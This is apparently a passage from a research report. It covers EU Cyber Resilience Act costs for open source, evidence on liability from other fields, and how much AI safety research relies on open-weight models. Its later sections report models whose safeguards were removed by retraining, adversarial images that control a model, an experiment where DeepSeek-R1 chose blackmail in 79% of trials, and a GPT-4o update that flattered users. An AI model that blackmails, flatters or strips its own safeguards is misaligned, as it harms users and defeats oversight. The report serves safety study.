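A private fork is a company's own copy of an open source project, which the company changes and maintains by itself. Lawson warns that forks are an expensive way to comply with the CRA, at about $258,000 per release cycle for the average organisation. The calculation is:

86 forks × 60 hours per fork × $50 per hour = $258,000

The fork and hour figures come from 236 responses to Boysel and Lawson's survey, which the foundation ran in late 2025 to study the returns on contributing. Respondents described forks they kept for any reason. Companies had private forks long before the CRA, and the estimate does not separate out any they created to comply with it.

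The $258,000 average is a poor guide to what a typical company spends. Only 45% of the organisations surveyed kept private forks, and the 236 responses come to roughly that share of the 567 organisations, so the average probably leaves out those with none. Size matters even more, since organisations with fewer than 250 employees spent about $7,350 per release cycle, while those with more than 5,000 spent about $557,600.

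The hourly rate is a worldwide median for developers' pay, so the estimate would double for a company whose engineers cost $100 an hour. The estimate depends as much on how often a company releases software. Lawson calls the burden "annualized", but a company that releases four times a year would spend four times the quoted amount.

Above all, the estimate is a gross cost. A company that gave up its forks would still have to prepare its changes for the original project, persuade the maintainers to accept them and keep up with new versions. Maintainers would reject some of the changes because no other user needs them. The saving from contributing is therefore smaller than $258,000, but the calculation does not show how much smaller.

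People often repeat the number without these limits. The summary of OpenSSF's podcast episode *CRA Deadlines & the True Cost of Open Source Compliance* (2026) describes it as a "hidden $250,000-per-release financial toll". OpenSSF belongs to the Linux Foundation, and Boysel and Lawson conclude that foundation membership brings the best return of any kind of contribution, at 4.8 times its cost. It is still plausible that forks are costly, since anyone maintaining a separate copy has to repeat work that others are already doing.

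### A project that stopped, and started again

The maintainers of at least one project, croniter, responded to the CRA by declaring it abandoned, as critics had feared. They did so on 15 December 2024, days after the CRA entered into force. Croniter is a small Python library that works out when a scheduled task should next run. In a notice on the *croniter* page of PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, the maintainers wrote that the code did not meet the new requirements and could not be distributed, "especially in a European context". They warned that they might remove it altogether after 15 March 2025.

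*Maintainer considering removing project due to CRA obligations and uncertainty* (Larson, 2024) summarised the discussion for a mailing list on open source compliance. The maintainer was considering removal partly because he was unsure what the CRA required and worried about fines of up to €15 million. He also had little time for the project and did not know whom he could safely give it to. Larson mentioned xz-utils, a compression tool in which a new maintainer had hidden a back door earlier that year.

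According to the notice, development had stopped "some time ago", but the changelog lists 13 releases in 2024 before the notice. Although several were tiny fixes, they show that the project was still active. The most likely explanation is that the CRA led someone who was already close to leaving to quit, much like the volunteer with a €300 surplus.

The fear was probably mistaken, given the exemption for unmonetised projects. Carrez (2025), in *croniter being abandoned*, called the decision "clearly an overreaction". He was writing to the developers of OpenStack, a free system for running cloud services, which used croniter in at least four of its components. They still had to respond, and over the next two weeks they discussed switching to another library, maintaining a fork, or copying croniter's main file into their own code.

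In the end they had no urgent need to do any of this, because the maintainer agreed to hand croniter to the community around Pallets, a group of popular Python projects. PyPI now has version 7.0.0, published in November 2026, and the notice is gone from the page. Open source lost some of one maintainer's time, but users kept the library. If the package had been less popular, there might not have been anyone willing to take it over.

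Others considered smaller steps than leaving. One commenter on croniter's page proposed a disclaimer that the project did not comply with the CRA. On the mailing list, Daniel Thompson-Yvetot (2024) suggested that worried developers could label their software a beta version, unfit for commercial use. Dirk-Willem van Gulik replied that courts would look at how people used the software, and that if the label did work, lawmakers would soon write a second CRA. For an unmonetised project, the label would be pointless and could make finished software look unreliable.

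### The predictions of 2023

In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, warned that potential costs would make it "impossible in practice" to keep providing Python to Europeans, as ADMIN Magazine's *Cyber Resilience Act Poses Risk to Open Source Projects* (2023) reported. Python and PyPI are still available in Europe. The widespread blocking that the Linux Foundation predicted in September 2023 does not seem to have happened either. Manufacturers could not have missed it, and in January 2026 half of them were still simply waiting for projects to release fixes.

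Some of the warnings may still have been right when people made them, because they were about drafts that lawmakers then changed. The Python Software Foundation had asked for an explicit exemption for public software repositories. By January 2024 it was welcoming improvements to the text, according to Slashdot's *Python Software Foundation Says EU's 'Cyber Resilience Act' Includes Wins*.

The Open Source Initiative made a prediction that is easier to test against the final law. It argued that developers might withdraw their code rather than work out whether the rules applied to them, because they dislike legal risk and rarely have lawyers. That is roughly what happened with croniter, but the survey responses suggest that most developers carry on when they are unsure.

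The Act's main duties do not apply until December 2027, so it is too early to judge how companies will behave. The number of questionnaires volunteers receive could change, and volunteers may react to the first fines against manufacturers.

### How to detect a change in contributions

The surveys record intentions, and croniter is a single case. To find out whether the CRA changed what people do, a researcher would need to compare projects that the law might affect with similar projects that it probably does not. Fermigier points out that the CRA covers devices and installed software but not web services, so one could compare libraries that companies mostly build into devices with libraries that they mostly use to run websites. Comparing projects by nationality would work less well, because an American library can end up in a camera sold in Paris.

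Suppose that the device libraries had 1,000 active maintainers before the CRA and 900 afterwards, while the web libraries went from 1,000 to 930. (These numbers are invented.) The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(900 − 1,000) − (930 − 1,000) = −30

The web libraries lost 70 maintainers for reasons unrelated to the CRA, so only the other 30 departures count as its effect. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed at the same rate without the CRA. A researcher could check whether their rates matched before September 2022, when the Commission published its proposal. A fall in late 2024 followed by a recovery after the guidance of July 2026 would be much stronger evidence of a CRA effect than a slow decline.

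Comparing projects with and without a donation link would test a narrower fear about donations, whose status was unclear until that guidance. Researchers should also count how many new packages established authors publish.

The study would have to be large to detect a small effect. If 10% of maintainers normally leave each year and the CRA raised this to 11%, a simple comparison would need about 15,000 maintainers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Public code repositories hold records on that scale, but a survey of 109 people is far too small to detect such a change.

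AI-written code makes these records harder to interpret. A maintainer with an AI tool can produce many more changes than before, so the number of changes could rise even as people leave. Counting the people who review and approve changes over many months would be better, although some accounts may now be automated. The subtraction removes AI's effect only if AI sped up work on device software and web software equally. It may well not have, because the two often use different programming languages, and AI tools may be better at some than at others.

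The effect of flaws found by AI is harder to separate from that of the CRA, because both arrived at the same time and affect the same people. Lawson reports that published vulnerabilities across 14,204 open source projects rose by 394% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. She attributes much of the rise to automated scanning and wider coverage of projects. Submissions to the US standards agency NIST grew by only about a third in the same period, which suggests that much of the jump comes from how the foundation counts. Even so, maintainers have more reports to deal with. Some will quit from exhaustion, which a careless researcher would blame on the CRA. Others will publish many security fixes, which could make it look as though the CRA had increased contributions.

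Researchers also can't simply subtract all the extra reports, because the CRA may have caused some of them. Companies preparing for it are auditing the components they use, often with the same AI tools. Maintainers could help by recording who sent each report and whether the sender mentioned the CRA, as Stenberg began to do with his counter.

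## What did liability do to suppliers, volunteers and researchers in other fields?

The CRA is too recent for a study of that kind, but people in other fields have faced legal risk for decades, and researchers have measured some of its effects. The best evidence comes from the United States and concerns companies that sold raw materials for medical implants, volunteers at charities, and researchers who look for security flaws in other people's products.

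### The suppliers who stopped selling to implant makers

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The joints began to break up inside patients, and the many lawsuits that followed bankrupted Vitek in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which still had money. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses.

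DuPont routinely told implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that they had to rely on their own medical judgement. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, while DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the jaw implants. Other suppliers faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants at about the same time.

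DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others wanted the implant maker to promise to cover their legal losses and to prove it had the insurance to do so.

Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model. Suppose that the keenest implant maker would pay at most 1 for a unit of material and that the others would pay anything between 0 and 1. The supplier has no production costs but expects to lose an amount *l* in legal costs on each unit it sells. Its most profitable price is:

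price = (1 + *l*) / 2

With no legal risk (*l* = 0), the price is 0.5 and half of the implant makers buy. If *l* is 0.6, the price rises to 0.8 and only a fifth buy. Once *l* reaches 1, no customer will pay enough to make the sale worthwhile, so the supplier leaves the market. It loses little by leaving if it sells the same material to many other industries. Polymer makers earned only a tiny fraction as much from implants as they did elsewhere.

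To measure the damage, Galasso and Luo counted 46,645 American medical device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. They compared narrow fields of technology in which at least 80% of patents concerned implants with all other medical device fields. After 1990, the other fields averaged 2.06 patents a year each. Implant fields had previously averaged 0.52 fewer than the others, so their expected average was 1.54. They actually averaged 0.56 fewer than that, a shortfall of 36%.

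There is good evidence that the loss of suppliers contributed to the fall in implant patents, though it may not have been the only cause. Patients might also have wanted fewer implants, or implant makers might have feared being sued themselves. Galasso and Luo therefore excluded jaw and breast implants, where most of the failures had occurred, and they found no significant drop in implant operations. Implant patents also fell more among American companies than among foreign ones. The foreign companies sold to the same American patients but could more easily buy materials abroad.

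The 36% fall in patents does not measure lost benefits to patients, since some of the missing devices might have failed as badly as Vitek's. Galasso and Luo value the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but this figure does not fully count the injuries that people avoided. The suppliers' own research on polymers did not decline measurably, even at DuPont, so the decline in innovation was among their customers.

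Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It exempts suppliers of raw materials and components for implants from liability if they take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and their material is not defective. A supplier can ask the court to dismiss a case early, before the legal bills grow. Early dismissal was probably the most valuable part of the Act, since DuPont had already won its trials under existing law. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the Act in five cases and won them all.

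Implant patents returned to their earlier level, relative to patents on other devices, four or five years after the Act. By then, implant makers had also found new materials and offered suppliers better insurance, so it is unclear how much of the recovery the Act caused.

DuPont resembles the author of a free software library or a company that releases model weights. Each supplies something with many uses, earns little or nothing from any one use and cannot supervise what others build with it. DuPont's warning to customers served much the same purpose as an "as is" clause, but it did not stop patients who had never agreed to it from suing.

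But DuPont's customers needed a new delivery for every batch of implants, whereas anyone with a copy of a library or model can keep using it after the author withdraws. DuPont was also an attractive target for lawsuits because it was wealthy, and few hobbyists are. The comparison therefore fits a large AI company better than a volunteer, and it applies to the company's next release rather than to models people have already downloaded.

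### When liability leads to safer products

Liability can also encourage innovation, because a company that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Higher liability costs were associated with more product innovation at low to moderate levels, and the relationship reversed only at very high levels. The paper estimated that liability raised the average company's spending on research and development, relative to its size, by 15%. It compared different companies at one time, so part of this effect may be due to companies with risky products also having more to research.

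Studies of changes in the law support the same conclusion. In a 2017 study, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who had less to fear from lawsuits may have been less willing to pay for safer equipment.

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 to see what happens when people sue a device's maker directly. Major lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. While one was active, the defendant was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new device in the same category. Other companies in that category also sought fewer approvals, but the drop was smaller. New devices returned soon after the case ended, and patenting and new devices in other categories did not fall.

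The devices that companies introduced during and after the litigation were also safer than earlier ones. The delay may have been partly a legal tactic, because a claimant can present a new design as evidence that the old one was defective. The EU's directive limits such arguments.

These manufacturers are like companies that sell software or access to an AI model. They control the design, and customers may pay more for a safer version. The comparison fails for someone who gives the product away, because making it safer brings in no extra income to pay for the work. It is also weaker for a company that releases a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards the company paid for.

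### Did immunity bring in more volunteers?

In the 1980s, American legislators worried that lawsuits were scaring people away from charity work. Newspapers reported that the parents of a boy in Little League, a children's baseball organisation, had sued his coach after a ball injured his eye. Between 1984 and 1997, 29 states and the District of Columbia gave all volunteers some immunity from civil lawsuits. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 extended basic protection to the rest of the country.

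The federal Act protects people who cause harm through ordinary negligence while volunteering for a non-profit organisation or a government body. It does not cover gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or motor vehicle accidents. The organisation can still be sued, and a volunteer may still need a lawyer to claim the immunity.

Volunteers faced little risk from lawsuits even before these laws. Horwitz and Mead (2009), in *Letting Good Deeds Go Unpunished*, searched 40 years of written court decisions and found 60 cases against volunteers other than directors. Only seven were straightforward negligence claims. The charity was almost always a defendant too, so the volunteer's own savings were rarely at stake. Yet in a 1988 Gallup survey of directors of non-profit organisations, 16% said they had withheld their services for fear of liability, while only 2% had ever faced a lawsuit.

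Horwitz and Mead tested whether immunity affected volunteering, using seven national surveys from 1988 to 2001 with 19,132 respondents. About 57% of people with some immunity had volunteered in the past year, compared with 48% of those without. After adjusting for income, education, religion and other differences, they estimated a gap of 8.4 percentage points for basic immunity and 9.2 points for stronger immunity.

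After adjustment for the year of the survey, the estimated gap for basic immunity fell to zero and the one for stronger immunity fell to 3 points, which could easily be chance. Horwitz and Mead reply that so many states changed their laws at about the same time that the adjustment may remove a real effect along with the trend. That is possible, but it means that their data cannot separate the effect from the trend.

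The 2001 survey is a particular problem. It was the first conducted by telephone rather than in person. Horwitz and Mead's published figures imply that about 73% of its respondents had volunteered, compared with 47% in the earlier surveys. The federal Act was in force by then, so all the 2001 respondents count as having immunity. Without them, the unadjusted volunteering rate is about 48% both with and without immunity.

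Horwitz and Mead also tested the federal Act separately and found no effect in states that had previously lacked immunity. Their evidence is therefore too weak to show that immunity caused people to volunteer. Their estimate that immunity generates $4.4 billion worth of volunteering a year should carry little weight, because it relies on results that were not adjusted for year.

The charity volunteer is the closest match for the hobbyist who maintains a software library. Both give their time, can quit easily, and seem more likely to worry about a lawsuit than to face one. Horwitz and Mead suggest that giving volunteers accurate information about the risk may work better than giving them immunity, and be fairer to accident victims. This fits the case of croniter, whose maintainer probably had no duties under the law that alarmed him.

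A charity can choose, train and insure its volunteers, but a hobbyist who publishes code alone has nobody to share a claim with. She would probably not qualify for the federal immunity for volunteers, because she is not working for an organisation, although someone who volunteers for an open source foundation might. Her mistakes can also affect many more people than a volunteer coach's.

### Researchers who look for security flaws

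Outsiders who examine products on their own initiative find most critical security flaws. They may break a contract that forbids taking the software apart, or the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) also restricts bypassing the technical protections on copyrighted software. These rules are separate from those on compensation for defective products, so a researcher can get into legal trouble without having made or supplied anything.

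A researcher can reduce the legal risk by asking the manufacturer for permission. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) tested how well this works. Two academics and two independent researchers emailed 75 makers of consumer software and electronics, asking each for permission to study one product. If a company ignored the email, most of the researchers followed up with a letter to its lawyers. It was hard to find people to send the requests, and two who withdrew said they feared retaliation from companies.

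Gamero-Garrido and colleagues counted results from 53 companies, leaving out those that might never have received the request and a few with which the team broke off correspondence. Fifteen companies gave permission, five refused, ten replied without deciding and 23 never answered. Academics received permission from 13 of 33 companies, and independent researchers from 2 of 20. Only two of the 15 companies that agreed set no conditions, and four wanted control over what the researcher published.

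The gap between academics and independents is unlikely to be due to chance, but only four people sent the requests, so companies may have been responding to those people's reputations as well as to their universities. A company's silence is also not a threat, since it may tolerate research that it does not want to approve in writing.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also surveyed 110 researchers about whether legal risk had changed what they did. About 38% agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a particular target. About 22% had received legal threats, and two people had been defendants in court. One respondent had kept quiet about a flaw for ten years. The team had invited 1,369 people, and those with legal problems to report may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could be lower. They could also be higher, because the survey would have missed anyone who had left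 the field.

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that researchers facing legal risk abandoned projects, avoided whole topics and kept flaws secret. A stranger offered one researcher a large sum for a collection of undisclosed flaws. The article draws on interviews from *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) with 36 researchers who had experienced legal risk in the United States or Britain, and eight professionals who support such researchers. The interviews cannot show how common such experiences are, because Park and Thomas chose people who had already run into legal risk.

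A safe harbour may not fully reassure researchers. The DMCA, for example, now has a temporary exemption for good-faith security research, but some researchers still do not feel safe. The risk they mentioned most often was breaking a contract, such as a website's terms of service, which an exemption from copyright rules does not remove. Sometimes a letter from the researcher's lawyer was enough to end a threat, which suggests that access to legal help can matter as much as the wording of the law.

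European researchers can face criminal charges too. The disclose.io project, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, keeps a list called *Research Threats*. It includes a German programmer who was fined €3,000 for unauthorised access after finding a flaw while examining software for a customer. Recital 75 of the CRA urges member states to address this problem, but does not require them to. According to disclose.io's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*, only Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal have passed protections.

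These researchers most resemble people who red-team a closed AI model through a company's website, where the company sets the terms and can cut off access. They are less like people who test open models. Someone who downloads the weights can test them on her own machine without entering anyone else's system, although a restrictive licence can still create a contract risk. If she publishes an altered model, she also becomes a supplier, with risks more like DuPont's.

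### When does liability drive people out?

Liability is most likely to drive people out of an activity when they gain little from it, could lose a great deal, cannot control how others use their work and have no insurance or solvent partner to cover the loss. DuPont was in this position with the jaw implants. It had earned almost nothing from them, and the company that designed them was bankrupt.

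Changing even one of these conditions can make a difference. Implant patents fell less at the six companies with the most medical device patents than at the rest, and industry accounts suggest that these six could afford to insure their remaining suppliers. The device makers in the later study controlled their designs and earned money from them. They delayed new products during a lawsuit but then released safer ones. None of the studies varied the conditions one at a time, so it is hard to say which matters most.

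The possible loss from a lawsuit includes the cost of defending it, even for a defendant who wins. DuPont left a market without having lost a single trial, and most of the researchers who dropped projects had never been to court. A rule that protects people only at the end of a long case may therefore come too late to stop them from leaving.

A hobbyist who publishes a free library gains little from it, can't control how it is used and probably has no insurance, so her decision to publish depends largely on how much she thinks she could lose. A large company that releases model weights has more money to defend itself, but also more to lose. If open release earns it little, it could keep its next model private and continue its own research, as DuPont did with polymers, but outsiders would have one fewer model to study.

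## How much AI safety research depends on open models?

If a company keeps its next model's parameters private, outsiders can usually still send the model questions. That is enough for some safety research, but other research is impossible without the parameters. How much outsiders would lose therefore depends on what they are trying to find out.

### What each level of access allows

*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) distinguishes black-box access, where a user sees only the model's answers, from grey-box access, where the provider also returns some extra information, such as the probability of an answer. White-box access opens up the whole model. Authors draw the boundaries differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts fine-tuning on a tester's own data as grey-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026)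 puts it in a separate category with training data and source code. It is clearer to list what the researcher gets:

| Access | Research it permits | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Testing for harmful or false answers, red-teaming by hand | Why the model gave an answer |
| Output probabilities | Measuring how close a model came to answering differently, more automated red-teaming | The computations behind the probabilities |
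| Fine-tuning through a provider | Testing whether new training data weakens safe behaviour | The choice of training method, and what changed inside the model |
| Downloadable weights | Interpretability, attacks calculated from the parameters, new safeguards | Which training examples led to a behaviour |
| Weights, training data and checkpoints | Finding out when and why a behaviour arose | Mainly what the researcher can't afford to run |

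A model's probabilities can reveal a weakness that its answers don't show. Suppose two models both refuse a dangerous request, but one had a 99% chance of refusing and the other 55%. A tester who sees only one answer from each can't tell them apart, but the probabilities would show her that the second model nearly complied.

Some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models but control how the training works. Few researchers seem to use this option. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined 137 papers that used closed models, and in almost all of them researchers only sent prompts and studied the answers. The only eight that fine-tuned a closed model came from a separate search for such papers.

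Miller and colleagues also analysed 258 papers that needed a model's weights. About 67% fine-tuned a model, 27% examined its internals and 27% compressed it to run on cheaper hardware. These papers cover all kinds of language model research, not just safety. Readers can't tell from the two totals whether open or closed models are more popular, because the team searched for each group separately and reviewed many more papers on open models.

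Checkpoints are copies of a model that its developer saved at different stages of training. If a model begins to flatter its users between two checkpoints, a researcher with the training data can look at the data it learned from in that period. A few developers, including the makers of OLMo, publish both checkpoints and training data, but Miller and colleagues found no open training data for any of the eight model families they studied.

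### One interpretability study, step by step

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examines how the safety behaviour of language models is linked to the language of the conversation. It uses three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2.

The researcher first runs the model on a large amount of text and records its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a series of layers. This version of Llama has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers for every token.

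Individual numbers are hard to interpret, because the model spreads one concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. The researcher therefore trains a sparse autoencoder, a separate and much simpler network that rewrites the activations as a combination of recurring patterns, called features:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *x* is the list of activations for one token, *b* is a fixed starting point, each *d* is a feature and each *f* is how strongly that feature is present. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training forces the strengths to be "sparse", meaning that nearly all of them are zero for any one token. Because only a few features are active per token, a person can look at the texts that activate a feature most and guess what it represents.

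The researcher then looks for features related to the behaviour. In an invented example, a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in English but only 60 of the same requests in Swahili. The researcher finds a feature that is strong when the model refuses in English and weak when it answers in Swahili.

So far this is only a correlation. To test whether the feature helps cause refusals, the researcher adds a multiple of *d* to the activations at one layer while the model is running and lets the later layers continue from there. If the model now refuses 90 of the Swahili requests, and a random change of the same size has no effect, the feature probably helps cause refusals. The researcher would also check that the model still answers harmless requests, since refusing everything would not make it usefully safer.

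Both the recording and the change require access to the inside of the model, which an ordinary customer of a closed model doesn't have. That customer receives only text, whereas a researcher running Llama can read the 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers its layers produce for every token.

The researcher needs access to the model's internals, but not a personal copy of the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes two shared facilities, one American and one European, that run open models and let researchers read the models' internal states remotely. A company could offer the same service for a closed model, but Miller and colleagues point out that companies have commercial reasons to limit such access, including the risk of exposing intellectual property.

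Open weights also let researchers share the expensive parts of this work. *When Safety Speaks a Language* involved training 60 sparse autoencoders, one for each layer of Llama and Qwen. For Gemma 2's 42 layers, the team could download Gemma Scope, a set Google DeepMind had already trained and released. Outsiders can do little with such tools unless they also have the model's weights.

### Testing models that users can change

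Red-teamers who have a model's weights can calculate inputs that make it fail. In one paper that Miller and colleagues reviewed, specially designed images controlled a model's output more than 80% of the time. This matters for any product that reads images from strangers.

Users can also retrain an open model, so testers have to consider what it could do after someone has tampered with it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides free software for testing open models as released and after such tampering. When it came out, there was little public evidence that the leading developers of open models ran rigorous safety tests.

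In a test before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained them for harmful purposes and reported that they still did not reach its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

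### Can safeguards survive modification?

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this with the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as safeguards added later, without a significant loss of performance. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The experiment required control over training, so access to finished weights would not have been enough.

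Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on that experiment, also describe its limits. The model could still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. The filter also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when it covers a whole scientific field, and less well against general tendencies such as toxic language. A version of filtering proved ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Even a model that withstands thousands of steps of retraining (each a small adjustment of its parameters) might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them only tens of dollars.

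Safeguards added after the main training have done worse. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands of harmful training examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best last for only several hundred steps. Inventors tend to overestimate their own defences, which is a good argument for outside testing, and outside testers need the weights to run the attacks. Testing may not overcome every limit, however. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) sets out theoretical limits on defences that try to slow harmful retraining, and suggests looking at cryptography and different model designs instead.

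Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, grouped by stage in a model's life. They also checked what developers had published about ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, taking one from each organisation:

| Stage | Unsolved problems | Example | Models whose developers mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Which kinds of harm can filtering prevent? | 6 of 10 |
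| Training | 3 | How can a model resist retraining and stay useful? | 0 of 10 |
| Testing altered models | 4 | How can anyone test thousands of variants? | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing in stages | 3 | If a developer keeps some layers private, can attackers reconstruct them? | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing models | 3 | Can a hidden identifying mark survive later changes? | 0 of 10 |

Developers may have done work that they did not mention. Even so, the table suggests that outsiders can't count on them to solve these problems and publish the solutions. Casper and colleagues add that private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models.

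### How many safety papers use open models?

There is no complete count of AI safety papers by the models they used. The best partial measure is *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It used a language model to classify 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from annual reviews of the field. The access figures cover 330 papers that used identifiable models.

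| Models used | All 330 papers | 93 highly cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both open and closed | 64.2% | 72.0% |
| Open only | 25.8% | 12.9% |
| Closed only, through a public interface | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| A company's internal models only | 1.8% | About 3% |

Ninety percent of the papers used at least one open model, but fewer may have needed one. Papers that used both open and closed models might have included an open model only for comparison, and some that used only open models might have worked just as well with closed ones.

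The mix of topics is a better guide to what researchers need. Interpretability made up 104 (about 22%) of the 477 contributions that the author scored for dependence on advanced models. Nearly all of this work needs access to a model's internals, so without open weights most outside researchers would have to stop or train their own models. The same is true of research on tamper-resistant safeguards. A reasonable guess is that at least a fifth of published safety research needs access to a model's weights, and that a much larger share benefits from open weights.

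The scores also show that safety research rarely needs the most advanced models. In 64.4% of the contributions, the main result needed no AI model or came from models well behind the best. In another 32.9%, stronger models improved the work but were not essential. Only 2.7% depended on the most capable models of their time. In interpretability, 86.5% of the contributions were in the first group. Researchers could therefore continue much of that work for years on weights they already have, even if legal risk stopped new releases.

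These figures are approximate. The author checked only ten of the language model's scores by hand and agreed with five, but the other five differed by only one level on a four-level scale. The annual reviews also leave out unpublished work inside companies, which probably depends most on the newest models.

Broader counts also show that open models are common in research. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Of those published since 2023, 53.6% used an open-weight model and 47.8% used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, with many using both. About a third of the papers that used these closed models relied on at least one that the company has since shut down, so nobody outside the company can repeat those experiments exactly. A safety researcher who found dangerous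 behaviour in one of those models can no longer demonstrate it to others.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found 157,446 papers across science as a whole that used language models. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the papers that relied on a single model family used an open-weight one. About 60% of those papers used Chinese models, and half used Alibaba's Qwen. The supply of open models for research therefore depends heavily on the decisions of a few Chinese companies.

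### What companies and their invited testers can do

AI companies have the strongest models, and their staff can study them from the inside before anyone else. In the LessWrong dataset, leading AI companies took part in 36.3% of the papers with known affiliations but 52.0% of the highly cited ones. Outsiders could not have done some of this work. For *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI used its o1 model before release, when no outsider had a comparable model, to show that a model could reason about written safety rules before answering.

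Some outsiders also get private access to companies' models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, American and British government institutes have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and METR, a non-profit, and Apollo Research have run pilots with companies. A company can also give such testers a version that never refuses requests, which helps them find out what the model can do. Such access is probably more useful than any open model for measuring the dangers of the newest systems.

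But private access depends on the company's consent. Outsiders often get only the public interface, and access to a model's internals is still rare. AI companies may also prefer academics to independent researchers, as product makers did when researchers sought permission to look for security flaws. A company that chooses its own testers can leave out the ones most likely to embarrass it.

Results from open models may not apply to the strongest closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models about a year behind, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates the gap at only several months. The gap in most research is wider than either estimate because researchers mostly use small models. Dong and colleagues found that 44% of mentions of open models with a known size were of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters,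 and *When Safety Speaks a Language* used models of about this size.

How much safety research needs the most capable models depends on the subject. A small model may be too weak to deceive its supervisors, so it is a poor test of methods for catching deception. In work on controlling and monitoring models, 8.9% of contributions depended on the most capable models, the largest share of any subject. But some worrying behaviour appears in both open and closed models. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave AI agents the chance to blackmail someone, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79% of trials in the main scenario.

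Interpretability research on open models carries over only partly to closed ones. A company can apply a method that outsiders developed on Llama to its own closed model, but it has to find the features again. They may work differently there, and outsiders can't check whether they do.

Closed models are sometimes the right thing to study. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for research on evaluating, comparing or interpreting models. That conclusion is convincing for interpretability but is too broad for evaluation. If millions of people use a closed chatbot, someone should test it, even if the company later changes it and nobody can repeat the test.

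### Who is left without access?

Researchers with no connection to an AI company would lose the most without open weights. Nearly 90% of the papers in Miller and colleagues' open-model sample had an author at a university, though this partly reflects how much academics publish.

Open models are free to download, but running a large one costs money. Dong and colleagues measured how unevenly research institutions used each kind of model, on a scale where 0 means equal use and 1 means a single institution accounts for all of it. In 2026, open models with more than 70 billion parameters scored 0.90, compared with 0.82 to 0.83 for closed models and small open ones. Countries where more papers used open-weight models also tended to be richer. A researcher without powerful computers may find it easier to pay a few dollars to query a closed model than to run a large open one.

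Companies also block some requests about biology, chemistry and nuclear technology to prevent misuse, and their filters can stop legitimate research. Researchers can avoid those filters by using an open model, but a biologist may find it just as unhelpful if its developer removed biological data from its training.

Governments can also suspend access to a model, as the US government did with Anthropic's Fable in 2026. Open weights are useful for long projects because neither a government nor a developer can switch off a model that researchers have already downloaded.

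### What openness costs

The same permanence is dangerous when a model turns out to be harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

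Open developers also can't see how people use their models, and users can switch off any included filters. The UK AI Security Institute warns that people can undo the safeguards built into current models within minutes. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted some 7,000 public models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards.

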